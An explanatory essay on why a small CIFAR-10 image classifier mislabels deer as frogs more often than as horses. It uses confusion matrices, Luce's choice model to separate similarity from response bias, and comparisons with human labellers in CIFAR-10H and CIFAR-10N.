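# Do image classifiers confuse the animals that people think look alike?

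## What a classifier's confusions are, and why calling a deer a frog seems odd

An image classifier is a program that assigns each image one label from a fixed list. Most classifiers today are neural networks, programs with many adjustable numbers that a training procedure sets using labelled examples. When a classifier gives an image the wrong label, researchers call the pair of true and wrong labels a confusion. People have firm ideas about which confusions are understandable. They can see why a classifier might mistake a wolf for a husky, but not why it would mistake a wolf for a teapot. But it isn't obvious that a neural network's confusions should follow those ideas.

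Higham and Higham (2018) trained a small network to sort tiny colour photographs into ten classes, six of them animals, for *Deep Learning*, a tutorial aimed at mathematicians. The network labelled 81.1% of the test photographs correctly. Of the 1,000 deer in the test, it labelled 823 as deer, 39 as frogs, 36 as cats, 33 as birds, 33 as horses, 18 as airplanes, 10 as dogs, and the other eight as trucks, ships or automobiles.

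Most people would have expected horse to come first by a wide margin. Machine-learning researchers expect it too, and build it into their experiments. *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise* (2016) deliberately corrupts training labels to imitate real mistakes between similar classes. For these photographs, it changes deer to horse, truck to automobile and bird to airplane, and swaps cat with dog. *Drainage* (2025) uses almost the same list and describes it as standard practice. Singh and Pakrashi found in *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?* (2026) that when human labellers disagree over one of these photographs, they also tend to confuse deer with horse.

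Some of the network's most common errors are between classes that look alike. Of the 382 cats it got wrong, it labelled 135 as dogs, about twice as many as it gave any other label. It labelled 55 of the 95 mislabelled automobiles as trucks. The most common wrong label for horses was deer (58 of 172). But horse doesn't stand out among the wrong labels for deer, though it seems the obvious one to expect.

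### From pixels to a label

The photographs come from CIFAR-10, a standard collection for testing classifiers. According to Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset*, it contains 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels, 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing, with 1,000 test images per class. The classes are airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. They don't overlap, and pickup trucks, which might have fit either automobile or truck, are in neither.

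A photograph reaches the network as 3,072 numbers, a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel. Higham and Higham's network passes these through five blocks of arithmetic. The first block slides 32 small filters across the picture. Each filter is a five-by-five grid of weights. At each position, it multiplies the values beneath it by these weights and adds up the results. For example, the simpler filter (1, −1) gives the difference between two neighbouring pixels, so its output is large wherever there is an edge. The block then keeps only the largest value in each small patch, which halves the picture's width and height from 32 to 16. The next blocks do much the same to the previous block's output, reducing it to 8 by 8, then 4 by 4, and finally to a list of 64 numbers.

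That list is the network's representation of the image, and it is all the final step has to work with. Nobody decides what the 64 numbers should stand for; training settles the filters, and the filters settle the numbers. The final step computes a score for each of the ten labels, each score a different weighted sum of the 64 numbers. An operation called softmax then raises *e* to the power of each score and divides by the total:

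probability of label *s* = e^(score of *s*) / sum of e^(score) over all ten labels

The results are positive and add up to 1, so we can read them as probabilities. The classifier's answer is the label with the highest probability.

The classifier labels a deer as a frog when the image's 64 numbers produce a higher score for frog than for any other class. The label doesn't show how close the scores were. A deer scored 41% frog and 40% horse gets the same label as a deer scored 99% frog.

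### Nine equally wrong answers

During training, the network sees each photograph with one correct label. Erkek, Balci and Halay (2026), in *Experimental Analysis of Neural Network-Based Image Classification on the CIFAR-10 Dataset*, write each label as a list of ten digits, which for a deer has a 1 in the fifth place and 0 everywhere else. The usual penalty, called cross-entropy or log loss, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct label. Training adjusts the weights a little at a time to lower the average penalty.

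This penalty does not depend on how the network divides the rest of the probability. Suppose it gives a deer photograph 60% deer, 30% horse and 10% frog. The penalty is −ln 0.6, or about 0.51, and it would be the same if the horse and frog figures were swapped. The targets don't encode which animals look alike either. Any two of them differ in exactly two places, so deer is as far from horse as from frog or truck.

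*Making Better Mistakes* (2019) describes two training methods that use a tree of categories. One makes the size of the penalty depend on where in the tree a mistake falls. The other replaces the single correct answer with a soft label, which spreads probability over all the labels and gives less to those farther from the true one. Ordinary training uses neither method. Singh and Pakrashi point to the same gap to explain why eight networks so often agreed unanimously on photographs that had divided people. They say that single labels carry no information about which images are ambiguous.

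Whatever a network learns about which classes are near each other must therefore come from the pictures. Two images with similar representations get similar scores, so if some deer photographs share with frog photographs the features that the filters respond to (perhaps a brown shape on green, though that is a guess about these particular deer), frog will score well on them. In experiments that scored each mistake by its distance in a category tree, *No Cost Likelihood Manipulation at Test Time for Making Better Mistakes* (2021) reports that plain cross-entropy came close to the best result, even against methods designed to make mistakes less severe. Networks often learn a sensible ordering of classes without being given one, which makes the deer more puzzling, if anything.

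### Reading the table, and how far to trust it

A confusion matrix is a table that counts how often a classifier gave each label to images of each true class. Higham and Higham put the true classes in columns and the network's labels in rows, but many authors do the reverse, so the layout is worth checking. The cells on the diagonal count correct answers, and every other cell counts confusions.

The deer column shows how the network labelled the 1,000 deer, and all the deer counts given so far come from it. The deer row shows what was in the pictures that the network labelled deer. The network used that label 1,092 times and was right 823 times, or 75.4%. The pictures wrongly labelled deer were mostly of birds (66), horses (58), cats (56) and dogs (49), with only 21 of frogs. The network can confuse two classes more often in one direction than in the other. For example, it labelled 58 horses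 as deer but only 33 deer as horses.

Higham and Higham trained the same network twice, with and without a technique called dropout. Dropout sets the output of randomly chosen units to zero at each training step, here with a probability of 15% in the first three blocks and 35% in the fourth, so that the network can't lean too heavily on any of them. The aim is to stop it memorising accidental details of the training pictures. All units are active again at test time. Overall accuracy hardly changed, at 81.1% with dropout and 80.1% without, but the deer column did:

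| Label given to a deer | With dropout | Without dropout |
|---|---|---|
| deer | 823 | 795 |
| frog | 39 | 28 |
| cat | 36 | 44 |
| bird | 33 | 43 |
| horse | 33 | 37 |
| airplane | 18 | 15 |
| dog | 10 | 31 |
| truck | 5 | 3 |
| ship | 2 | 3 |
| automobile | 1 | 1 |

Frog drops from first among the wrong labels to fifth in the second table, so someone who had seen only that table would have written about deer and cats instead of deer and frogs.

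Chance alone could have produced frog's lead in the first table, where frog's count is 39 and horse's is 33, a difference of 6. For two small counts out of the same 1,000 images, the standard error of the difference (the typical size of its random variation) is roughly the square root of their sum, or about 8.5 here. Another thousand deer could easily have reversed the order. The drop in the dog count from 31 to 10 is too big to dismiss as chance, so the two trainings probably did produce networks that classify deer differently. With one run of each, we can't tell whether the difference came from dropout or from the random numbers each training starts with.

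Some of the pattern holds both with and without dropout. Other animals accounted for 151 of the 177 errors with dropout and 183 of the 205 without, where an even spread over the nine wrong labels would have given them about 98 and 114. The network clearly separates animals from vehicles better than it separates one animal from another. Horse was not the most common wrong label in either case, and that needs explaining more than frog coming first does.

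Even this weaker version depends on how the confusions are counted. If deer labeled as horses and horses labeled as deer are added together, the pair has 91 confusions with dropout and 79 without, compared with 60 and 48 for deer and frog. That puts horse ahead of frog in both cases, though bird and cat are still about level with horse or ahead of it. Raw counts also need correcting for response bias, the tendency to give some labels more often than others regardless of the image. This network used the label "frog" about 1,100 times and "horse" about 950.

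### A weak network by current standards

All of this concerns an old kind of network that was weak even for 2018. *Lessons learned from manually classifying CIFAR-10* (2011) reports that the best accuracy at the time was about 80%, roughly the same as the tutorial network's, and that its author scored about 94% when classifying 400 of the images by hand. Small networks of this sort are still used as teaching examples. The one that Erkek and colleagues trained in 2026 peaked at about 75% on images held back from training.

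The best systems now classify about 99.6% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly. *DINOv3* (2025) reports that accuracy for a large network trained without labels, with only a simple final step fitted to the CIFAR-10 classes. Most of the rival networks in the same comparison score between 99.3% and 99.5%. There has been little room to improve since at least 2022, when *Efficient Adaptive Ensembling for Image Classification* reached 99.612% by combining networks. Some of the remaining errors may come from the labels, since *When VLMs Meet Image Classification* (2025) points out that test sets in the CIFAR family contain some wrong ones.

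At 99.6% accuracy, a network makes 40 mistakes on the whole test, or about four per class. Four errors are too few to show much about whether the network tends to mistake deer for horses or for frogs. The better the classifier, the fewer confusions there are to study. Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026) warn in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* that people and networks can appear to agree on clear pictures because both so rarely err. Researchers who want enough mistakes to compare have to distort the pictures or find a harder test.

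ImageNet, the usual harder test, is a large photograph collection whose standard version has 1,000 classes, many of them animal species and dog breeds. A network tested on it can confuse two terrier breeds, which CIFAR-10 does not label separately. *DINOv3* reports that the best conventionally trained networks improved from 59.3% accuracy in 2012 to 89.5% in 2023, which still leaves about one image in ten wrong.

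### Four things "human-like errors" can mean

Saying that a network errs as people do may mean that it **confuses the same classes**. Calling a deer a frog seems odd in this sense, which one can test by comparing the network's confusion matrix with a human one. Xu, Bikakis and colleagues (2024) propose a score for this in *Measuring Error Alignment for Decision-Making Systems*. For each true class, the score compares how the network and the people spread their errors over the wrong labels. It leaves out correct answers because two accurate observers will have similar confusion matrices whatever their mistakes look like. The score needs only the two matrices, so the people and the network need not have seen the same photographs.

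It may instead mean that **the same images are failed**. The usual measure is error consistency, which asks how far two observers succeed and fail together beyond what their accuracies alone predict. Take two observers who are each right 80% of the time. If their errors were unrelated, both would be right on 64% of images and both wrong on 4%, so they would match on 68% by luck. Error consistency is Cohen's kappa, a general formula for agreement beyond chance:

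(observed match − chance match) / (1 − chance match)

If these two observers match on 84% of images, the result is 0.16 / 0.32, or 0.5. A result of 0 means they agree no more often than they would by chance, and 1 means they agree perfectly. The measure does not depend on which wrong labels they gave. A person who calls a blurred deer a horse and a network that calls it a frog count as agreeing, because both are wrong.

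A stricter criterion is that two observers give **the same wrong label to the same image**. Xu, Bikakis and colleagues compare this to a multiple-choice exam, where two students who keep choosing the same wrong option probably share a misunderstanding or have met a badly worded question. Their measure, misclassification agreement, keeps only the images that both observers got wrong and calculates kappa on the labels they chose. Two observers can have identical confusion matrices and still score low on this measure, for example if each calls ten deer horses, but not the same ten.

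Finally, it may mean that **the mistake looks reasonable to a person afterwards**. The same 2024 paper compares two hypothetical systems of almost equal accuracy, one that classifies bears as cats and one that classifies bears as books, to raise the question of which mistake people would find more acceptable. People can judge a mistake without having made it themselves, but they have to see the picture, and a confusion matrix contains no pictures. Some of the 39 deer may be brown smudges in wet grass, 32 pixels across, for which frog is a forgivable answer. If a deer were standing side-on in good light with its antlers visible, even horse, the confusion everyone expected, would look like a bad mistake.

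## What confusions can reveal about similarity

Long before anyone trained a network on photographs, psychologists showed people letters, colours or Morse code signals and recorded which ones they mixed up. They assumed that the more alike two things are, the more often people mistake one for the other. If the same holds for a classifier, its confusion matrix roughly shows which classes lie near each other in its representation. But the number of deer that a classifier labels as frogs also depends on things other than similarity, and most of the theory is about separating their effects from the effect of similarity.

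### Mistakes and distance

The psychologist Roger Shepard described how confusions relate to similarity in his 1957 paper *Stimulus and response generalization*. He treated each stimulus as a point in a "psychological space", where things that seem alike are close together. In his model, an observer can mistake one stimulus for another or, independently, mix up the responses (by pressing the wrong key, for example). In both cases, the probability of a confusion falls exponentially with distance, so each extra unit of distance multiplies it by the same fraction. If we define similarity as e^(−distance), identical things have a similarity of 1, and things three units apart have a similarity of about 0.05. Only confusions between stimuli matter here, because a network can't mix up responses by pressing the wrong key.

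Thirty years later, Shepard (1987), in *Toward a universal law of generalization for psychological science*, proposed that much the same curve describes generalisation, the tendency to respond to a new thing as one has learned to respond to a similar one. Shepard and Kannappan (1990), in *Connectionist Implementation of a Theory of Generalization*, summarise the reasoning. Suppose a bird eats a berry and falls ill. The berry belongs to some range of harmful berries, but the bird doesn't know where that range begins or ends. The more another berry differs from the first, the fewer of the possible ranges it falls inside. Averaging over all the possible ranges gives a curve close to an exponential.

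The early evidence came from simple stimuli such as shapes, colours and speech sounds. In *The Universal Law of Generalization Holds for Naturalistic Stimuli* (2023), Marjieh, Jacoby and colleagues tested the law on photographs, including 120 of animals, and found that an exponential curve fitted people's judgements very well. But in *Ad hoc conceptual pacts generalize to undiscussed objects* (2025), which used abstract figures called tangrams, a quadratic curve fitted somewhat better than an exponential one, and a straight line fitted worst. The exact curve matters little for reading a confusion matrix, as long as confusions become rarer with distance.

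The theory's account of learning matters more for classifiers. Shepard and Kannappan expect that as the bird tries more berries, its responses will depend less on general likeness and more on which berries are actually harmful. A CIFAR-10 network learns from 5,000 labelled pictures of deer and 45,000 of other things. If horses look very much like deer, they'll probably cause many of the errors early in training, and training will push the network towards whatever tells the two apart. So if the network rarely calls deer horses, it may have learned a small but reliable difference between them, even if its filters respond to both in similar ways.

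### Separating likeness from bias

A simple formula, usually named after the mathematical psychologist R. Duncan Luce, separates similarity from response bias. Johannesson (1997), in *Modelling Asymmetric Similarity with Prominence*, gives it in this form:

probability of answering *j* to item *i* = b_j·s_ij / (sum of b_k·s_ik over all labels *k*)

Here b_j is the bias towards label *j*, and s_ij is the similarity between *i* and *j*. Similarity is the same in both directions, and everything has a similarity of 1 to itself. The observer chooses each label with probability proportional to its bias times its similarity to the item.

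In a test with only two labels, deer and frog, and a similarity of 0.1 between them, an observer with equal biases labels 0.1/1.1, or about 9%, of deer as frogs and the same share of frogs as deer. If the bias towards frog doubles, the share of deer labelled as frogs rises to 0.2/1.2, about 17%, and the share of frogs labelled as deer falls to 0.1/2.1, about 5%. The similarity hasn't changed, but anyone looking only at how the deer were labelled would think the animals had become more alike.

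The way out is to use both directions. Write n_ij for the number of images of class *i* that received label *j*. Dividing the mistakes by the correct answers for the same class cancels the long sum:

n_ij / n_ii = (b_j / b_i)·s_ij

n_ji / n_jj = (b_i / b_j)·s_ij

If we multiply the two lines, the biases cancel as well, leaving the square of the similarity:

s_ij = √(n_ij·n_ji / (n_ii·n_jj))

Dividing the first line by the second cancels the similarity instead, and gives the bias towards *j* relative to *i*:

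b_j / b_i = √((n_ij / n_ii) / (n_ji / n_jj))

In the example with the doubled bias, the two ratios are 0.2 and 0.05. Their product is 0.01, and its square root is 0.1, the similarity we started with.

The model was designed to describe people who see the same stimulus many times and don't always give the same answer. A trained network always gives the same photograph the same label, so chance only affects which photograph of a deer it gets. This means *i* stands for a class of 1,000 varied pictures, and the similarity describes two collections of pictures rather than two objects.

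### The deer, corrected

Higham and Higham's better network labelled 39 deer as frogs and 21 frogs as deer, and it labelled 823 deer and 893 frogs correctly. The similarity of deer and frog is therefore √(39 × 21 / (823 × 893)), or about 0.033. Higham and Higham did not calculate this. The similarities and biases below come from applying the two formulas to their published counts.

| Animal | Times called deer | Similarity to deer | Bias towards its label, relative to deer | Similarity to deer without dropout |
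|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 56 | 0.063 | 0.69 | 0.071 |
| bird | 66 | 0.061 | 0.66 | 0.059 |
| horse | 58 | 0.053 | 0.76 | 0.048 |
| frog | 21 | 0.033 | 1.42 | 0.029 |
| dog | 49 | 0.030 | 0.41 | 0.046 |

Frog is the most common wrong label for deer because the network gives that label so readily, but frogs rank fourth of the other five animals in similarity to deer. If the biases toward each label were equal, then for the same 823 correct answers the model would predict about 52 deer labeled as cats, 50 as birds, 44 as horses, 27 as frogs and 24 as dogs.

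The gap between horse and frog is about 2.7 times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance, and the network trained without dropout ranks them in the same order. Cat, bird and horse are too close to rank in the first network, but horse doesn't come first in either network. The correction removes most of what was odd about frogs, but deer and cat remain close after it.

### A label that collects errors

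The bias towards frog doesn't only affect deer. The same calculation puts frog ahead of every other animal, by a factor of 1.42 over deer and 2.2 over horse, with bird, dog and cat in between. We can see why by comparing how many errors each animal label took from the other animals with how many it lost to them:

| Label | Other animals given this label | Its own images given another animal's label |
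|---|---|---|
| cat | 275 | 332 |
| deer | 250 | 151 |
| dog | 228 | 298 |
| frog | 192 | 87 |
| bird | 180 | 223 |
| horse | 112 | 146 |

Frog is only the fourth most common wrong label, but it stands out because so few frog images are mislabeled. More than twice as many images are wrongly labeled frog as there are frog images given another label. Deer is the only other label that is wrongly applied more often than it is missed.

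A stronger system had shown a similar pattern six years earlier. In *Multi-column Deep Neural Networks for Image Classification*, Cireşan, Meier and Schmidhuber (2012) averaged the outputs of eight networks and misclassified 11.21% of the CIFAR-10 test images, a record low at the time. They noted that the frog class received most of the false positives from other animals, and that very few frogs were missed. Cats and dogs together caused 15.25% of their system's errors, and confusing the two accounts for about the same share of errors in Higham and Higham's better network.

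Different networks show the same bias towards frog, so it probably isn't an accident of one training run. People often favour an answer because they expect it more than the others. That doesn't explain the networks' bias, because each CIFAR-10 class has the same number of training pictures, 5,000. Perhaps a brown shape on green gets a high frog score whatever the animal is, but that can't be tested from the counts.

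### Checking the model on cycles

We can test the choice model on any three classes, such as deer, frog and cat. We multiply the confusions from deer to frog, frog to cat and cat to deer, then multiply the confusions in the opposite direction. Under the model, both products contain the same three biases and the same three similarities, so they should be equal apart from chance.

For deer, frog and cat, the products are 39 × 28 × 56 = 61,152 and 36 × 68 × 21 = 51,408. They differ by a factor of about 1.2, and with counts this small, chance could easily produce a difference of that size. So the counts that moved frog down the list are at least consistent with the model.

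The loop through deer, dog and cat is less balanced. One direction gives 10 × 154 × 56 = 86,240 and the other gives 36 × 135 × 49 = 238,140, nearly three times as much. All four loops among the animals that include the step from deer to dog are unbalanced in the same direction, by factors of 2.5 to 3.6. The low count of deer called dogs, only 10, seems to be the cause. Without dropout the count was 31, and the same loop balances almost exactly, at 245,613 against 250,536. The similarity of 0.030 between deer and dog is therefore the least reliable number in the deer table.

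Human data often fail this check too. De Soete (1984), in *On the Validity of Luce's Similarity Choice Model for Confusion Data*, tested the model's assumptions on ten published confusion matrices and found systematic violations of this one. Johannesson's comparisons suggest that the fit varies a lot with the task. The model's average error was small for one set of four symbols, but more than ten times larger in an experiment that paid people to underestimate how loud sounds were. So the estimates correct for the most obvious distortion, but they don't measure a fixed quantity inside the observer.

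### Tversky's objections

In *Features of Similarity*, the psychologist Amos Tversky (1977) argued against treating similarity as distance, because human similarity doesn't reliably follow any of the three rules that distances obey. The rules are that everything is at distance zero from itself, the distance from A to B equals the distance from B to A, and going from A to C by way of B is never shorter than going directly.

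He proposed comparing lists of features instead. In his contrast model, the similarity of *a* to *b* is

θ·f(features they share) − α·f(features only *a* has) − β·f(features only *b* has)

where f measures how prominent a set of features is, and θ, α and β set how much each part counts. People asked how similar *a* is to *b* tend to concentrate on *a*, so α is larger than β. It follows that a less prominent thing is more similar to a prominent one than the other way round. Of 69 students, 66 preferred to say that North Korea was similar to China, and only three preferred the reverse.

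Confusions can also be lopsided, with one item mistaken for another more often than the reverse. Researchers usually attribute this to response bias. To rule that out, Tversky and Yoav Cohen flashed pairs of block letters on a noisy screen and asked people only whether the two were the same. People knew one letter, the standard, in advance. They wrongly answered "same" 17.1% of the time when the other letter was contained in the standard, as F is in E, and 12.4% of the time when the standard was contained in the other letter. Since nobody had to name a letter, a preference for naming one over another can't explain the difference.

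On a ten-label test, this means that the model's estimate of bias may partly reflect similarity. The formula allows only one similarity per pair, so if deer photographs resemble typical frog photographs more than frog photographs resemble typical deer photographs, the difference will appear as a bias towards frog. Johannesson reports a reply by the psychologist Robert Nosofsky, who showed in 1991 that many asymmetries can be traced to properties of single items instead of pairs. Tversky's own theory also explains them by how prominent each item is. An asymmetry of that kind passes the cycle check just as response bias does, so the counts can't be used to distinguish the two. It is therefore safer to read the figure of 1.42 as a tendency towards frog, whatever its source, than as response bias. Tversky himself thought symmetry was a useful approximation in many settings.

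The rule about distance zero matters more for cats. Under this rule, the choice model gives every class a similarity of 1 to itself, however varied its pictures are. The network misclassified more cats than any other animal, and cat's estimated similarity to deer, bird and frog was about 0.06 in each case. A class about equally similar to three very different animals may contain many pictures that are hard to recognise as anything. If so, the estimated similarity between deer and cat is due more to the cat photographs than to how deer look.

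Tversky also argued that similarity depends on which other options are available. He asked students which of three countries was most similar to Austria. When the choices were Sweden, Hungary and Poland, 49% chose Sweden and 36% chose Hungary. When Norway replaced Poland, 14% chose Sweden and 60% chose Hungary. In his view, adding Norway led people to group the Nordic countries together, which made Austria seem more similar to Hungary.

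A simpler explanation is that people who think Austria is like the Nordic countries can all choose Sweden in one list, but have to split between Sweden and Norway in the other. Evers and Lakens (2014), in *Revisiting Tversky's diagnosticity principle*, repeated the studies with larger samples and asked people to rank the options as well as choose one, which removes the effect of splitting. Their choice data showed an average effect of 4.75%, about half of what Tversky had found with countries. The rankings showed almost no effect, 0.41% according to FORRT's *Features of similarity*, an entry in a catalogue of replications. Context can still affect similarity judgments in other ways. Goldstone, Medin and Halberstadt (1997), in *Similarity in context*, found that people reliably judged a target more like A than B, more like B than C, and more like C than A, which is impossible if similarity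 depends on a fixed set of distances.

How often the classifier mistakes deer for horses depends on the list of ten classes, in which horse is the only other hoofed animal. If the list also had moose and cow, some of the deer now labeled horse would probably be labeled moose or cow instead. The choice model doesn't allow for this, since it assumes that a new label takes the same proportion of answers from every existing one. The confusion counts therefore apply only to this list. The list also affects what the network learns, since a network that had to tell deer from moose might have learned different filters.

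### Three kinds of likeness

For the remaining rule, Tversky borrowed an example from William James. Jamaica is similar to Cuba because of geography, and Cuba is similar to Russia because of politics, but Jamaica and Russia are not similar at all.

Higham and Higham's network produces a similar chain. By the same formula, the similarity is 0.048 between bird and airplane, 0.047 between bird and frog, and only 0.008 between airplane and frog. These numbers don't break the distance rule, but they suggest the same mixing of meanings. Birds and airplanes have wings and are often photographed against the sky, while birds and frogs are small animals that sit among leaves.

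Animals can be similar in at least three ways that are easily mixed up. They can look alike in the shape, colour and texture of their bodies. They can be related, like deer and horses, which are both hoofed mammals. Or they can be found in the same places, so that photographs of them have similar backgrounds. When people say that a classifier should confuse animals that look alike, they mean the first kind of similarity.

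Animals that look alike are often related and often live in the same places. Marjieh and colleagues asked some people how similar two photographed animals were, and others how likely one was to have an enzyme that the other had, which is closer to asking about kinship. The answers correlated at 0.71. Cats and dogs are alike in appearance, kinship and habitat, so a network that confuses them could be responding to any of the three. Confusions between letters are easier to interpret, because letters have no habitat. When Cireşan and colleagues trained their networks on handwriting, the common confusions were between characters with similar shapes, such as D and O, U and V, g and q, and 4 and 9. Much of the difficulty was in distinguishing capital from small letters, and the error rate fell from 21% to 7% when case didn't count.

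Airplanes and birds are unrelated and differ in most details, but both appear in the sky, so it makes sense that a classifier would confuse them. Cireşan and colleagues thought it natural that their system did, but added that people could easily tell apart almost all the pictures it got wrong. Its confusions therefore don't show which pictures look alike to people.

Deer and frogs may be another such case. Even after the correction, the network's similarity between frog and deer is about seven times its similarity between frog and horse, which is only 0.005. The ratio is about the same without dropout. Deer and horses have similar bodies and are fairly closely related, so neither body shape nor kinship obviously explains the difference. Shared backgrounds in the deer and frog images might explain it, but we can't tell from the confusion counts.

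## Confusion tables of people and networks on the same photographs

Higham and Higham's network might have confused deer with frogs because their photographs share backgrounds, but a deer shrunk to 32 pixels may also be hard for anyone to recognise. Showing people the same photographs would help check this. If they make the same mistakes, the pictures are probably the cause.

### Sixty students, six to a photograph

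Ho-Phuoc (2018), in *CIFAR10 to Compare Visual Recognition Performance between Deep Neural Networks and Humans*, recruited 60 students to label the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test photographs. Each student labelled 1,000, so six students saw every photograph. They could practise on the training photographs for as long as they liked, and they worked without a time limit, some of them over several days. Five networks labelled the same pictures:

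| Who labelled the photographs | Correct |
|---|---|
| Wide residual network, trained with cutout | 96.96% |
| Residual network, trained with cutout | 96.18% |
| Residual network | 95.33% |
| Students, on average | 93.91% |
| Network-in-Network | 89.28% |
| LeNet | 80.86% |

Residual networks were the leading design at the time. Cutout is a training technique that hides a random patch of each picture. LeNet is a much older design and is about as accurate as Higham and Higham's network.

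Ho-Phuoc found that the confusion matrices of the three residual networks were close to the students', while those of the two weaker networks looked slightly different. Cats were the hardest class for the students and for all five networks. The closer match for the residual networks is only weak evidence that better networks make more humanlike mistakes, because Ho-Phuoc compared the matrices by eye, as coloured grids that include the correct answers, which make any two accurate observers look alike. LeNet made three times as many errors as the students, so its grid would have looked different from theirs even if it had divided its errors among the wrong labels in the same proportions.

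All six students mislabelled the same 29 photographs. Ho-Phuoc noticed that these seemed hard because they could pass for another class, as with cat and dog or deer and horse, rather than because of blur or noise. So people do make the confusion expected of the network, and the best network seemed less prone to it. Ho-Phuoc suggests that people try to make sense of the whole scene, while a network matches details to its training pictures, but he didn't test this. He also thinks that larger pictures would have helped the students.

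He ran a small test with random noise added to the pictures. The best network's accuracy dropped to 60.9%, while one extra person, who labelled 1,000 of the noisy pictures, got 90.1% right. The human figure is rough because it comes from only one person, but the gap is large. A person and a network can have similar confusion matrices on clean pictures and still perform very differently when the pictures get worse.

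### Pictures that are hard by definition

Ho-Phuoc also sorted the photographs by how many of the six students got them wrong:

| Students who were wrong | Photographs |
|---|---|
| 0 | 7,929 |
| 1 | 1,247 |
| 2 | 398 |
| 3 | 212 |
| 4 | 121 |
| 5 | 64 |
| 6 | 29 |

On the 7,929 photographs that all six students got right, the best network scored 98.64%. On the harder groups of photographs, almost all the networks did better than the students. Ho-Phuoc concluded that networks do better than people on hard images but are less reliable on easy ones.

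The students' own answers define the groups, so the students must score 100% on the first group and 0% on the last, however good they are. A seventh student would probably have missed a few of the "easy" photographs and got some of the "hardest" ones right, just as the networks did.

We can estimate how a new student would have done by leaving out each of the six in turn and looking at the photographs that the other five all labelled correctly. The student left out was also right on 7,929 of these and wrong on an average of about 208 (a sixth of the 1,247 that only one student got wrong), an accuracy of 97.4%. The best network would have scored at least 98.2% on the same photographs, even if all its errors outside the 7,929 had been on photographs that only one student got wrong. So on a fair comparison, the network beats a typical student on easy photographs too. When the other five students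 were all wrong, the one left out was right about 27% of the time.

The same counts show how much the network's errors overlapped with the students'. The best network made 304 errors. About 108 of them, more than a third, were on the 7,929 photographs that all six students got right, an error rate of 1.4%. The other 196 were on the remaining 2,071 photographs, a rate of 9.5%. The network was therefore about seven times as likely to misclassify a photograph that at least one student got wrong as one that every student got right.

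The students gave 3,657 wrong answers, and in 1,247 of those cases the other five students were right. Some of these 1,247 were probably slips, such as clicking the wrong button, so a human confusion matrix contains some errors that have nothing to do with how alike the animals look.

### What people call a deer

Six answers are too few to show how people divide over a single photograph. Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019), in *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, collected about 51 answers for each of the same 10,000 photographs. The 2,571 people they hired through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, each labelled 200 pictures. After dropping 14 people who failed checks with obvious pictures, they had 511,400 judgements, which they published as the CIFAR-10H dataset.

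Battleday, Peterson and Griffiths (2019), in *Capturing human categorization of natural images at scale*, fitted psychological models of categorisation to these judgements. They report that people saw the pictures enlarged to 160 by 160 pixels and were right 95% of the time on average. About fifty people judged each photograph, and accuracy on individual photographs ranged from 9% to 100%.

Ho-Phuoc's human confusion matrix shows colours without numbers, so we can't compare his students' exact counts for deer with the network's. But his remark about deer and horses fits what Singh and Pakrashi found about people who disagree over these photographs. Higham and Higham's network, by contrast, mistook deer for frogs or cats more often than for horses.

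Part of this difference may come from response bias. For *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*, Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2021) had 747 Mechanical Turk workers label the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training photographs, three workers per photograph. The workers tended to choose "horse" over "deer" and "automobile" over "truck". Even after a majority vote, "deer" and "cat" came up less often than the other labels. The network had the opposite bias.

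The choice model gives a rough estimate of the effect of bias. With equal biases, it predicted that the network would label about 44 deer as horses, instead of the actual 33. If we reverse the bias, so that the network favours "horse" as strongly as it actually favoured "deer", the prediction rises to about 58. Either number would make "horse" a more common wrong label for deer than "frog". The calculation is only an illustration, because people's preference for "horse" may be weaker or stronger than this. But deer and horses could be about as similar to the network as they are to people, and the network could still label fewer deer as horses.

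CIFAR-10N, the dataset that Wei and colleagues built, also shows how much human errors depend on working conditions. Individual workers' labels were wrong about 18% of the time, compared with about 5% in CIFAR-10H. The CIFAR-10N workers earned three cents for every ten pictures, with a bonus for labeling more than average, and no one checked their work with obvious pictures. Taking a majority vote of the three workers who labeled each picture cut the error rate to 9%.

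Workers mostly mislabelled animals as other animals, and often swapped trucks and automobiles. Outside the few most similar classes, their errors were spread fairly evenly over the labels, as we would expect from careless clicking. A network's confusion matrix could therefore resemble one group of people's more than another's just because one group had hurried more.

### Looking at the runner-up

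The best networks now make too few errors on CIFAR-10 for a useful confusion matrix, but a network still gives every picture a probability for each label. Peterson and colleagues use these probabilities to measure second-best accuracy, which is how often the network's second most probable label matches the label people chose second most often. When a network correctly labels a deer, its second most probable label could be horse or frog, so even correct answers provide some information. The measure is less informative when everyone agrees on a picture, and they found that about 30% of the photographs accounted for most of the disagreement in CIFAR-10H.

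They also compare the network's probabilities with the whole spread of human answers. This spread is a soft label, and the comparison uses cross-entropy:

−sum of (share of people choosing a label × ln of the network's probability for that label), over all ten labels

Suppose 80% of people call a picture a deer and 20% call it a horse. One network gives it 80% deer, 15% horse and 5% frog. Another gives it 80% deer, 5% horse and 15% frog. Ordinary training would penalise both equally, but scoring them against the human answers gives penalties of 0.56 for the first and 0.78 for the second. The first penalty is lower because that network gives horse a higher probability.

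This also makes it possible to train networks on human uncertainty. Peterson and colleagues trained eight kinds of network on CIFAR-10H, once with the soft labels and once with the usual single labels. They used 9,000 photographs at a time and kept the rest for testing. With soft labels, second-best accuracy was about 5% better on average. Ordinary accuracy on the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training photographs, which served as a test set here, rose from 83.5% to 84.5%. (Both figures are low because the networks had so few pictures to learn from.)

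The gain was larger on less familiar pictures. The least familiar were ImageNet pictures of animals and vehicles that only loosely fit the ten classes, such as ibexes and gazelles for deer and zebras for horse. Average accuracy on these pictures rose from 49.4% to 51.4%.

Any soft label might have helped, since soft labels discourage overconfident predictions. To check this, Peterson and colleagues further trained networks that had already learned from the 50,000 training photographs, using different kinds of labels. One alternative was mixup, which blends pairs of pictures and their labels without using human judgements. Another was a class average, which labelled every photograph in a class, such as deer, with the average of people's answers for that class. The scores below, for three of the eight networks, are cross-entropies against human answers on photographs held back from this further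 training.

| Labels used in further training | VGG | DenseNet | PyramidNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.54 |
| Single correct labels | 0.54 | 0.59 | 0.51 |
| Mixup | 0.47 | 0.36 | 0.49 |
| Human answers, averaged by class | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.36 |
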